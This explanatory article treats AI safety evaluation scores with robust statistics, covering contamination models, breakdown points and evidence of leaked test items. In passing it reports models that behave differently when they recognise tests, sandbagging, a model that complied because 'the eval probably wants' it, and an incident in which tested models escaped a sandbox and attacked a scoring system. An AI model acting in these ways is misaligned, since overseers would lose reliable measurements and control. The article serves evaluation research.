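# Robust statistics for AI safety evaluations with leaked, adversarial or misjudged test items

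## Safety scores, contaminated items and the idea of a robust estimate

Robust statistics deals with data that is partly wrong when nobody knows which part. Safety evaluations of AI models produce data of this kind. A developer or an outside tester gives a model a set of harmful requests, counts the unsafe answers and reports a percentage. If the model met some of those requests in training, or if a grader misread some of the answers, the percentage is off by an unknown amount. Robust statistics can be used to work out how large that error could be, and so which claims about the model would still hold.

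### How a safety score is made

An item is one test case: a request, the model's answer to it and a verdict on the answer. The verdict comes from a judge, who may be a person but is often another model. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, describes a test of political even-handedness in which one Claude model grades another's answers. Let y be 1 if the judge finds the answer unsafe and 0 if not. The observed failure rate on n items is the average of the verdicts:

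q = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

The running benchmark, an invented example used from here on, has 2,000 harmful requests and 20 unsafe answers, so its failure rate is q = 20/2,000 = 1%. Real failure rates are in a similar range. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) measured unsafe-response rates of 7.50% and 0.63% for two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts. Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 answered all 300 harmful requests in an election test safely, and that Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to 95.64% of risky requests about disordered eating, a failure rate of 4.36%.

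A contaminated item is a test item whose result does not show how the model would behave on a fresh case of the same kind. This can happen in several ways. The item may have been in the training data, so that the model learned the approved reply to that exact wording. An interested party may have chosen the item because it makes the model look good or bad. The model may recognise the request as a test and behave better than it would with a real user. The judge may also misread the reply and mark a harmful one as safe or a safe one as harmful. The contaminated fraction, ε, is the share of contaminated items in the test, or an assumed upper limit on that share.

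In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a testing programme that withholds its datasets from developers. NIST did so because test data that leaks into training inflates measured performance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Bias and sampling error

Safety claims are nearly always about how a model handles the wider universe of similar requests, not just the 2,000 in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across that wider universe. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes a distinction that matters more here. It distinguishes a benchmark score, defined as an average of 0s and 1s, from the score the same model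 would get on an idealised set of questions with as little contamination as possible. For safety tests, the equivalent of the second score is p, the failure rate on clean items, which is the rate the test would show if every contaminated item were replaced with a fresh case of the same kind.

Testers can't observe p directly. An estimator is a rule for calculating a guess at an unknown quantity from data, and the usual estimator of p is q. This estimate can be wrong because of sampling error, which comes from happening to test these 2,000 requests and not another 2,000. It can also be wrong because of bias, which is the error that would remain if a tester averaged the results of endless repetitions of the test.

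Sampling error is the easy one. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the paper by Keller and colleagues, gives the standard recipe for the simple average: divide the standard deviation of the results by √n. For 0/1 results with a 1% failure rate the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), about 0.0995, and dividing by √2,000 gives 0.22 percentage points. Safety papers often turn this into a 95% Wilson interval, a range that would catch the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests if every item were clean:

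( q + z²/2n ± z √( q(1−q)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies this interval to unsafe verdicts among judged responses, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) applies it to the share of safe dialogues in five test sets of 500 to 1,400 dialogues each. For the running benchmark, the interval is 0.65% to 1.54%. For zero failures in 300 requests, as in the election test, the upper limit is about 1.3%, so a model with a perfect score on a test that short could still have a higher failure rate than the running benchmark's.

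The formula takes in the number of failures, the number of items and the desired confidence. There is no place in it for ε.

The running benchmark can illustrate the effect of that omission. Suppose the model at first failed 60 of the 2,000 requests, or 3%. Someone then published 40 of those 60, and the developer trained the model to refuse those exact requests. The model learned nothing more general, so it still fails 3% of fresh requests of the same kind. A retest now finds 20 failures, so q is 1%, p is 3%, ε is 40/2,000 = 2%, and the bias is two percentage points in the model's favour. The table shows what happens if the tester builds a bigger benchmark with the same defect.

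| Items | Observed failures | q | 95% Wilson interval | Contaminated items (ε = 2%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 0.65% to 1.54% | 40 | 3% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 1% | 0.87% to 1.15% | 400 | 3% |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 0.96% to 1.04% | 4,000 | 3% |

A hundred times more items makes the interval about ten times narrower, but the bias stays at two points in every row, so the interval narrows around the wrong number.

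This depends on the new items being contaminated at the same rate as the old ones. If the tester instead adds 18,000 requests that the developer has never seen, the model fails 3% of them, which is 540, and the combined score becomes 560/20,000 = 2.8%. The estimate improves because ε falls from 2% to 0.2%, and a larger test with the same ε would not have helped.

Asking the same questions more often does not help either. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* collected 5 answers to each prompt and then, in a separate run, 150. The overall unsafe rate went from 7.50% to 7.54% for one model and did not change for the other, although the longer run exposed two to three times as many prompts that could produce a failure. If some of the prompts had leaked into training and distorted the rate, thirty times the data would presumably have reproduced the same distortion.

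How much a bias matters depends on the claim. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared original with paraphrased questions across 47 public models and found that contamination mostly lifted the models' scores together, so the ranking seldom changed. That is some comfort for leaderboards. It is less comfort for safety, since "the model complies with fewer than 2% of harmful requests" is a claim about a level, and a bias that all models share leaves every level wrong. (The benchmarks in that study tested knowledge and reasoning, and leaked safety items may behave differently.)

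### Robust statistics and the breakdown point

Statisticians met this problem long before language models existed. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with seeing it clearly in a 1960 paper on sampling from contaminated distributions. Tukey showed that some standard methods go badly wrong when the data depart from the assumptions by an amount that looks negligible. He also pointed out that people notice gross departures, so the practical worry is those that are barely detectable or undetectable. The same is probably true of safety tests. People have a fair chance of noticing that half of a benchmark's items are in the training data, but a much smaller chance if only 2% are.

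In 1964, the Swiss statistician Peter Huber modelled the problem by assuming that a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary unknown source. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives how this contamination affects the average and the median. It can shift the average by any amount, because the contaminating values can be arbitrarily extreme. The median, the middle value when the data are sorted, has a limited worst-case bias. For normally distributed data with 5% contamination, Loh's formula puts that bias at about 0.07 standard deviations, however extreme the contaminating values are. A robust estimate is one that bad data can shift only by a limited amount.

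Huber also devised a compromise between the two that is still in use. *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (2026) used it to combine 800 item scores for each AI system under comparison. The procedure starts at the median and estimates the spread of the scores around it. Scores near the centre get full weight, and those further out get progressively less. It then recomputes the weighted average until the result settles. If the estimated spread is zero, the procedure returns the ordinary average. This would happen on the running benchmark, because 1,980 of the 2,000 results are identical.

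Frank Hampel added the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. Huber explains it by comparing an estimator to a bridge, in a comparison that appears on a textbook page reproduced in Loh's notes. One can ask whether a small disturbance has only a small effect on the bridge, how strongly the bridge responds to a tiny push, and how large a load makes it collapse. The breakdown point corresponds to that load. David Donoho and Huber gave the version for finite samples in 1983. As Davies and Gather (2005) state it in *Breakdown and Groups*, when k of the n values in a sample are replaced with any values at all, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction k/n at which the replacements can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

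A small example helps. Five testers record how many minutes each needed to talk a model into breaking its rules: 11, 12, 14, 15 and 18. The mean and the median are both 14. Now the last tester types 1,800 in place of 18. The mean jumps to 1,852/5 = 370.4 minutes, and a longer slip of the finger could take it as high as one likes. The median is still 14. With two wild values out of five the median can rise to 18 at most, which is still a time that somebody recorded. With three, the middle value is itself a wild one. So the breakdown point is 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median. In large samples these fractions approach 0 and 1/2. (Loh counts the largest number of replacements an estimator survives, which gives 0 and 2/5 here. The two conventions differ by one data point.)

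### Scores that cannot leave 0–100%

The mean collapsed in that example because a time in minutes can take any value, whereas a verdict can only be 0 or 1. One contaminated item on the running benchmark can therefore shift q by at most 1/2,000, or 0.05 percentage points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a similar shift on BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark. A better detection method found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes, Anthropic marked them as incorrect, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. That change is small, but nine items would be nearly half of all the failures on the running benchmark, and safety tests tend to report low failure rates.

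The textbook definition of breakdown doesn't help here, because it requires the estimate to go to infinity, and a failure rate must lie between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the definition implies that no estimate of a failure rate ever breaks down. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, acknowledge this difficulty with quantities of limited range, which David Tyler had raised in discussion of their earlier paper. Genton and Lucas, in *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations*, describe earlier definitions in terms that suggest a solution, which is to define a critical region and say that breakdown occurs when some arrangement of bad data moves the estimate into it.

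For a failure rate, the natural critical region is the edge of the range, 0% or 100%. Measures of spread, which cannot fall below zero, provide a precedent. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven values, five of them equal to 1.3. Changing one more value to 1.3 reduces the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) to zero, which statisticians by convention count as breakdown. Breakdown takes one change in eleven for that sample and five in eleven if all the values differ, so the breakdown point can depend on the data as well as on the estimator.

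The breakdown point of a plain failure rate q is the smaller of q and 1 − q. The running benchmark has 20 failures in 2,000 items, so changing 1% of the verdicts is enough to push its failure rate to 0%. Pushing it to 100% requires changing the other 99%. The better a model looks, the fewer altered verdicts it takes to give it a perfect record. A model with no failures is already at 0%, so its breakdown point is zero and the measure is no longer informative.

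Most claims fail well before the edge. For the model with 60 failures on clean items, hiding every failure requires contaminating 3% of the benchmark. Contaminating about 1% is enough to hide 21 failures, which leaves 39, or 1.95%, and makes the false claim of "fewer than 2%" look true. The more useful quantity for a particular claim is therefore its contamination tolerance, the largest ε at which the claim still follows from the observed results.

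A high breakdown point is also not worth much by itself. An estimator that reports 50% whatever the data can never break down, and Davies and Gather note a similar constant estimator for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Huber thought it was as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point close to 50% as to use a method with one below 5% without thinking about it.

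In *Robust fitting of the binomial model*, Ruckstuhl and Welsh (2001) looked for a formula that would do for pass–fail results what the median does for times in minutes. When each observation is a single pass or fail, they could not improve on the maximum likelihood estimate, which here is just the observed failure rate. Improvement becomes possible only when each observation combines several trials. So the tester with 20 failures in 2,000 may as well keep reporting 1%, and can usefully add the range of clean failure rates that fit those results for a given ε.

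## Random, chosen and selective contamination

The range of clean failure rates that fit a test result depends on which items are contaminated as well as on how many. In the running benchmark, the leak contaminated 40 of the 2,000 requests, or 2%. All 40 were among the 60 failed requests, so the leak hid two-thirds of the failures and cut the failure rate from 3% to 1%. If the 40 requests had been chosen at random, on average only 1.2 of them (3% of 40) would have been failures. The leak would then have hidden 2% of the failures, and the rate would have fallen only to 58.8/2,000, or 2.94%.

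### Random contamination

Huber's 1964 model treats the observed data as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εH

P is the distribution of clean results, H is any distribution at all, and Q is the distribution that the tester samples from. With pass–fail verdicts, each distribution reduces to a single number, the chance of a failure:

q = (1 − ε)p + εh

Here h is the failure rate on the contaminated items. It can be anything from 0 to 1, so the contaminated results can be arbitrarily misleading. But each item is contaminated independently with probability ε, regardless of the result it would otherwise have given.

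Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, set out what that condition does. They give each item two results, a clean one and an erroneous one, of which the tester sees only one without knowing which. Let f be the failure rate the contaminated items would have had if they were clean, and g the failure rate on the other items. Then

p = (1 − ε)g + εf
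q = (1 − ε)g + εh

and subtracting the first line from the second gives the bias:

q − p = ε(h − f)

Under random contamination, f equals p because the contaminated items are a fair sample of all items. Even if every contaminated item looks safe (h = 0), the bias is only −εp.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes the adversary in Huber's model as able to add bad data but unable to see or remove good data, so planted items fit the formula too. If someone plants 40 flattering requests in a pool of 1,960 clean ones, the formula holds however carefully they chose the 40, because the other 1,960 results don't change.

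### Chosen contamination

Now let the adversary look at all n results first and replace any εn of them. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) gives this model its usual name, "nasty noise". *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives an equivalent condition, which is that the total variation distance between the clean and the observed results is at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For pass–fail verdicts the only event of interest is a failure, so the condition becomes

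|q − p| ≤ ε

The adversary can now set f = 1 and h = 0 in the bias equation by overwriting only failures, as long as any remain. Horowitz and Manski point out that Donoho and Huber's breakdown point already assumes this kind of contamination.

The adversary is only a tool for calculation. Contamination that happens to affect the failing items does the same damage as if a person had picked them out.

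### Subtractive contamination

Results can also go missing. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, describe this as selective censoring, in which each result stays in the data with a probability that depends on what it is. If a failure stays with probability a and a safe answer with probability b, the observed rate is

q = ap / ( ap + b(1 − p) )

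A tester who reports every safe answer but only half of the 60 failures gets a failure rate of 30/1,970, or 1.52%. Vallinayagam and colleagues use two scales for ε in this model. The more convenient one for a benchmark defines ε as the share of results that the adversary deletes. The limits are then q ≤ p/(1 − ε) for failures and 1 − q ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − ε) for safe answers.

The table applies each contamination model to 2,000 items with a clean failure rate of 3% and ε = 2%, so contamination can affect 40 results. The figures are calculated from the formulas above.

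| Contamination | What happens to the 40 results | Lowest q | Highest q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picked by lot and replaced | 2.94% | 4.94% |
| Chosen | Picked after inspection and replaced | 1.00% | 5.00% |
| Subtractive | Picked after inspection and deleted | 1.02% | 3.06% |

Random contamination can invent failures but can hardly hide any. Deletion works the other way round.

Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the contamination models are about equally powerful once ε is rescaled. For example, telling two distributions apart under total variation contamination of ε takes, up to a constant factor, no more samples than under Huber contamination of 2ε. But the theorem allows contamination to push results in either direction. When the direction of a fault is known, it matters a great deal which contamination model applies. Suppose two AI models have clean failure rates of 1% and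 3%. Chosen contamination of 1% can make both show 2%. Random contamination of 2% can also make them indistinguishable, but mainly by raising the safer model's rate, to as much as 2.98%. If the fault can only hide failures, random contamination of 2% leaves the safer model at 1% or below and the other at 2.94% or above, so they remain easy to tell apart.

### Unequal items and shared sources

All three models use a single ε for the whole test, although a request that has been online for three years is more likely to have leaked than one written last week. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each item its own contamination probability λᵢ. The observed result is

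Zᵢ = (1 − Bᵢ)Xᵢ + BᵢX̃ᵢ

where Xᵢ is the clean result, X̃ᵢ is the false one, and Bᵢ is 1 with probability λᵢ and 0 otherwise. The average of the λᵢ plays the part of ε. A test with a few trusted items and many doubtful ones is a special case, with λᵢ = 0 for the few and a value near 1 for the rest. For results with a limited range, such as verdicts, they show that a tester can ignore items above some level of contamination and lose little by it.

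Contamination can also affect groups of items together. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines an "oblivious" adversary, who can coordinate corruptions across items but must choose them before seeing any results. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) let a fraction ε of the data sources be malicious. Each malicious source supplies a whole batch of results, which may depend on the good batches. They assume that the good sources all draw from nearly the same distribution. This is often untrue of benchmarks, because one source may supply plain requests and another elaborate jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

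Suppose the 2,000 requests come from eight sources of 250 each, and one source, a jailbreak collection, accounts for 30 of the 60 failures. One of the eight sources then leaks at random. If it is the jailbreak collection, q drops to 1.5%. If it is one of the others, with four or five failures, q stays near 2.8%. The leak is random in Huber's sense, and his formula gives the average bias over many such leaks. But only one leak occurred, so the actual bias depends on which source leaked, and having 2,000 items does not reduce that variation.

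### Matching faults to models

A leak fits Huber's model when its cause is unrelated to how the tested model answers the leaked items. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a case that comes close. It found 37 of the 440 base prompts of SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, in its own safety training data, because both collections drew on public datasets. There is no sign that anyone picked the 37 for their difficulty, but they came through shared sources, so they probably did not leak independently of one another.

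Other leaks are broader. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes between leaks of the item itself, the document behind it, the event that later settled its answer, and the general pattern that the items follow. A leaked document contaminates every item written from it, so these items again share a source of contamination. A leaked pattern may affect the entire test, in which case ε is close to 1 and the observed rate carries almost no information about the clean rate.

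Angulo and colleagues also count answers that a model acquires during the test, for example by searching the web, as contamination. If an agent searches only after its own attempts have failed, it will contaminate only the items it would have got wrong, which makes this chosen contamination even though nobody picked the items.

Safety training on past failures has the same effect, and developers have a good reason to do it, since training a model on requests it already handles well gains little. *ReSI* (2026), for instance, builds some of its safety data from WildJailbreak attacks that had already succeeded. These attacks come from the collection's training split, so using them does not leak test items. But if a developer gathers failures from a pool that overlaps with a public safety test, the overlap will consist of failures, and f will be close to 1.

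Test recognition is harder to classify. Angulo and colleagues define contamination to exclude it, because no answer reaches the model, but it still biases a failure rate. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 adversarial prompts, chosen because they most often led the model to remark on being tested. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, and 79.8% when its reasoning treated the prompt as a safety test. The comparison is correlational, and prompts picked this way will overstate how common recognition is.

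Huber's model would be adequate if models recognised test items at random. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that recognition depends on how plausible the task is, which is a property of the item, so it may not be random. However, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no clear pattern in which of its research scenarios led a Claude model to mention testing. A tester also cannot reliably identify the affected items by reading the model's reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of six open models, but that signal had almost no correlation with whether a model mentioned being tested. If a model recognises the most suspicious scenarios, and those are the ones it would otherwise fail, the contamination is chosen. Without evidence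 against this link between recognition and failure, chosen contamination is the safer assumption, though probably a pessimistic one.

Wrong verdicts correspond to a restricted adversary in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), who may change a fraction of the labels but not the inputs. This restriction doesn't protect a failure rate, which depends only on the labels. The errors also can't be independent of f, because a judge can only miss harm in a harmful answer, so f = 1 for every such error. The one advantage is that the answers are still on file, so a second judge can read them.

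Dropped results fit the subtractive model, even when nobody is hiding anything. Zhuang and Aranguri left out 655 of their 27,500 answers, or 2.4%, as too short to grade. This omission hardly matters when the overall refusal rate is 44.7%. But on the running benchmark, a gap of 2.4% would be 48 items, more than twice the 20 failures observed. Outsiders can at least measure such a gap if the tester publishes how many items it ran and how many it scored.

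### The direction of the error

The sign of h − f gives the direction of the bias. On a refusal test, a leaked item usually comes with the approved reply, so h is near 0 and the model looks safer than it is.

On a test of dangerous capabilities, leaked solutions raise the share of dangerous tasks that the model completes, which makes it look more dangerous. Angulo and colleagues discuss an incident in July 2026 in which models under test on a cyber-capability benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into outside infrastructure. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. According to both accounts, the models also obtained answers by another route in the same runs. Scores from such runs overstate the models' skill at the set tasks, although the break-out is itself evidence of hacking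 skill.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, lowers a capability score. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists it among the ways a model might respond to recognising a test. A model can only deliberately fail tasks it could have done, so f = 1 and h = 0, which is again chosen contamination. Leaks and sandbagging in the same test could cancel out, leaving q close to p even though many items were contaminated.

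A model that recognizes a refusal test may behave more safely or less safely. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that runs from chat to robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may comply more readily if it thinks nothing real is at stake. In an example from *SayDo*, a model called its surroundings a simulated test, considered refusing, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. Zhuang and Aranguri found that Qwen3-32B refused 79.8% of the time when it took the prompt for a safety test, 42.6% when it took it for a test of its abilities, and 34.7% when it didn't take it for a test. In their data, then, even suspecting an ability test went with somewhat more caution.

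### When contamination depends on difficulty

The weakest assumption in Huber's model is that contamination is independent of difficulty. An invented example shows what happens when this assumption fails. The 2,000 requests consist of 1,500 plain ones, of which the model fails 1% (15), and 500 disguised ones, of which it fails 9% (45). The clean failure rate is therefore 60/2,000, or 3%. Then 400 requests leak, so ε = 20%, and the model refuses all of the leaked requests. The tester identifies and removes them.

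| Which 400 items leaked | Failures left | q | Rate after removing leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by lot (300 plain, 100 disguised) | 48 | 2.40% | 3.00% |
| Only plain | 56 | 2.80% | 3.50% |
| Disguised twice as likely (240 plain, 160 disguised) | 43.2 | 2.16% | 2.70% |
| Only disguised | 24 | 1.20% | 1.50% |
| All 60 failures and 340 others | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Removing the leaked items gives the right answer only in the first row. A mild link between leakage and difficulty causes a small error of 0.3 points in the third row, and a strong link halves the estimate. *PsychoSafe* removed its 37 leaked prompts and scored the other 403, which is sound if the 37 were of average difficulty. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) makes the related point that comparing scores on a clean subset with scores on the whole benchmark yields only a correlation.

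In the first four rows the leak is random within each category, so the tester can correct the estimate by computing a failure rate for each category and weighting the results. In the fourth row, 100 disguised requests remain clean and the model fails 9 of them. Weighting that 9% by a quarter and the 1% on plain requests by three-quarters recovers the overall rate of 3%. This correction doesn't work in the last row, because which items leaked depends on which ones the model fails.

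It is uncertain whether easier or harder items leak more in practice. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that easy items are shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard items written by specialists leak less. Neither measures this, and both concern capability benchmarks. If the same pattern held for refusal tests, leaks would mostly affect requests the model would refuse anyway, as in the second row. Training on past failures shifts the pattern towards the cases at the bottom of the table.

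For test recognition, Zhuang and Aranguri's figures allow a rough check. Among answers whose reasoning did not mention a test, the refusal rate was 34.7% overall and 38.8% when each of the 55 prompts counts equally. The overall rate is lower and gives more weight to prompts that seldom triggered recognition, so recognition was more common on prompts that the model tended to refuse even without it. Independence fails here, but in the milder direction, with f below p. These figures come from one model on a small and unusual set of prompts, and a four-point gap is weak evidence for relaxing the assumption elsewhere.

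## Evidence that safety tests are contaminated

### Published and newly written prompts

One way to look for leaked items is to give a model both published and newly written prompts and compare the results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) does this with ten guardrails, which are small models that allow or refuse requests to a larger model. Each guardrail judged 1,300 published prompts and 145 that Young wrote for the study. The published prompts were harmful requests from JailbreakBench, two sets of jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations that a guardrail should allow. About half of the new prompts present a harmful request as academic research or company business.

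Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it was right on 91.0% of the published prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, with 56.2% on published prompts and 49.7% on new ones. The comparison covers nine of the ten guardrails, and all nine did worse on the new prompts. Young suspected that leaked training data had inflated the published scores, and argued that buyers should judge a guardrail mainly by how it handles unseen prompts. Young conceded that the study cannot prove contamination, because a change in the kind of prompt could produce the same gap.

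Interpreting the gap requires knowing what each set contained, and the paper's counts are inconsistent. Its list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total of 1,445, and the extra 100 are benign. A separate breakdown by attack type is consistent with 1,445, but it assigns 401 and 299 prompts to the two jailbreak sets, which have 500 and 200 in the list of sources. The reported accuracies fit a total of 935 harmful and 510 benign prompts. On that count, 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are benign (38%), compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%).

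The difference matters because a guardrail's accuracy counts the benign prompts it allows as well as the harmful ones it refuses. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B was right on 97.3% of the benign prompts and 21.8% of the harmful ones, so its accuracy would fall on any set with few benign prompts, whether or not any prompts had leaked.

Young reports enough detail to estimate accuracy on the harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 33.8% of the 145 new prompts, or 49. It was right on 91.2% of benign prompts overall, so about 9 of the 49 were probably benign. That leaves 40 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 30%. It refused 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767. Subtracting the 40 leaves 727 of the 800 published harmful prompts, or 91%. The table gives the same calculation for all nine guardrails, with gaps in percentage points.

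| Guardrail | Reported gap | Published harmful prompts refused | New harmful prompts refused | Gap on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% | 26 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 33% | 25% | 9 |
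| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 48% | 2 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures. The guess about the ten benign new prompts could shift the figures for new harmful prompts by about 7 points at most.)

The mix of prompts accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop and about two-thirds of ShieldGemma-9B's. It accounts for none of Qwen3Guard-8B's drop, which is slightly larger after adjusting for the mix.

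### Why the gap is not an estimate of ε

The remaining drop could come from harder prompts. Across all the guardrails, 87.3% of the business-framed prompts and 73.8% of the research-framed ones got through, compared with 7.8% to 24.4% in the JailbreakBench categories. Young's examples suggest why. One JailbreakBench prompt is an outright request for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. Another new prompt is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would want a guardrail to allow.

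Accuracy varies almost as much among the published prompts. In one of the two jailbreak sets, 45.9% of prompts got past the guardrails, although those jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, before JailbreakBench (2024). If leakage were the main influence on accuracy, guardrails should do best on the prompts that had been online longest.

Suppose, even so, that the new prompts were a fair sample of what the published ones would look like if clean. Qwen3Guard-8B missed 9% of the published harmful prompts and 70% of the new ones, so q would be 9% and p would be 70%. Under chosen contamination the bias cannot exceed ε, so ε would have to be at least 61%. Under random contamination the bias is at most εp, so ε would have to be at least 0.61/0.70, or about 87%. If the new prompts are simply harder, ε could be zero. Young's data therefore fit anything from no contamination to contamination of nearly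 the whole public set. To narrow that range, a tester would need unpublished prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the published ones.

Young also put the prompts into seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young read as a sign that the model understands harm and does not merely match patterns. But every template contained the same prompts, so memorisation of leaked prompts would explain this result equally well.

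The smallest gap is also doubtful, because a score can stay level between two sets for reasons that have little to do with resistance to contamination. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly refused 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%. The other 38% presumably produced no readable verdict, in part because the model sometimes carried out the request instead of classifying it.

### A perfect detector on an overlapping test

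*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested protectai-v2, which detects prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text to make a model obey an attacker. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector scored 1.000 on a 50-item test that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench items that Neves and colleagues regard as unseen by the detector. They take this as evidence of memorisation.

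The score of zero makes the detector, protectai-v2, look worse than it is. It scored zero because it caught none of the harmful items at the cut-off in use, where it also flagged only about 1% of the benign ones. Half the items are harmful, so a detector that flagged every item would have scored 0.667. The AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, is the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher suspicion score than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and protectai-v2 got 0.600, so it could still tell the items apart slightly, though poorly.

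The two tests also differ in content. JailbreakBench items are mostly plain requests, harmful or benign, with no smuggled instructions, so there is no particular reason to expect an injection detector to flag them. The score of GuardNet, the detector that Neves and colleagues built, also fell between the two tests, from 0.92 to 0.71. A language model wrote the 50 items, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reproduced known attack patterns. They did not check whether the items appear in protectai-v2's training data. Young counts the benchmark they call blind as public, and a test is blind only for models that have not seen it.

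### Paraphrases in training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 directly, which was possible because its developers publish that data. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words or supply the insight needed to solve it. They converted the test items and about 260 gigabytes of training text into embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings), then used a language model to judge samples of the closest matches. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the items in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

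Developers usually remove leaked items by searching for stretches of shared text, but paraphrases share little text with the originals. No single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together caught 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP. A developer can therefore say in good faith that it has decontaminated its data while most of the paraphrases remain.

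They also measured how duplicates affect scores. They split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves of 125 items and wrote four duplicates of each item in one half. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with these duplicates. Each item therefore had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, which is their estimate of the natural rate for a given MBPP item, although here all 125 items had duplicates at once. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half with no duplicates than they did after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the clean version got worse during training.

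This makes contaminated items hard to count. A tester who found duplicates for 125 of the 250 items would put ε at 50%, yet the scores on all 250 have risen. Whether the other 125 are contaminated depends on the claim. Their results are a fair guide to fresh MuSR items, which the model would also find easier. They are a worse guide to reasoning in general. (Olmo 3 showed no gain on a related benchmark, but that is weak evidence because it scored near chance there from the start.)

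Spiesberger and colleagues studied coding and reasoning, and paraphrases may affect refusals differently. But safety tests could well be more exposed than coding and reasoning tests, because safety training uses many harmful requests.

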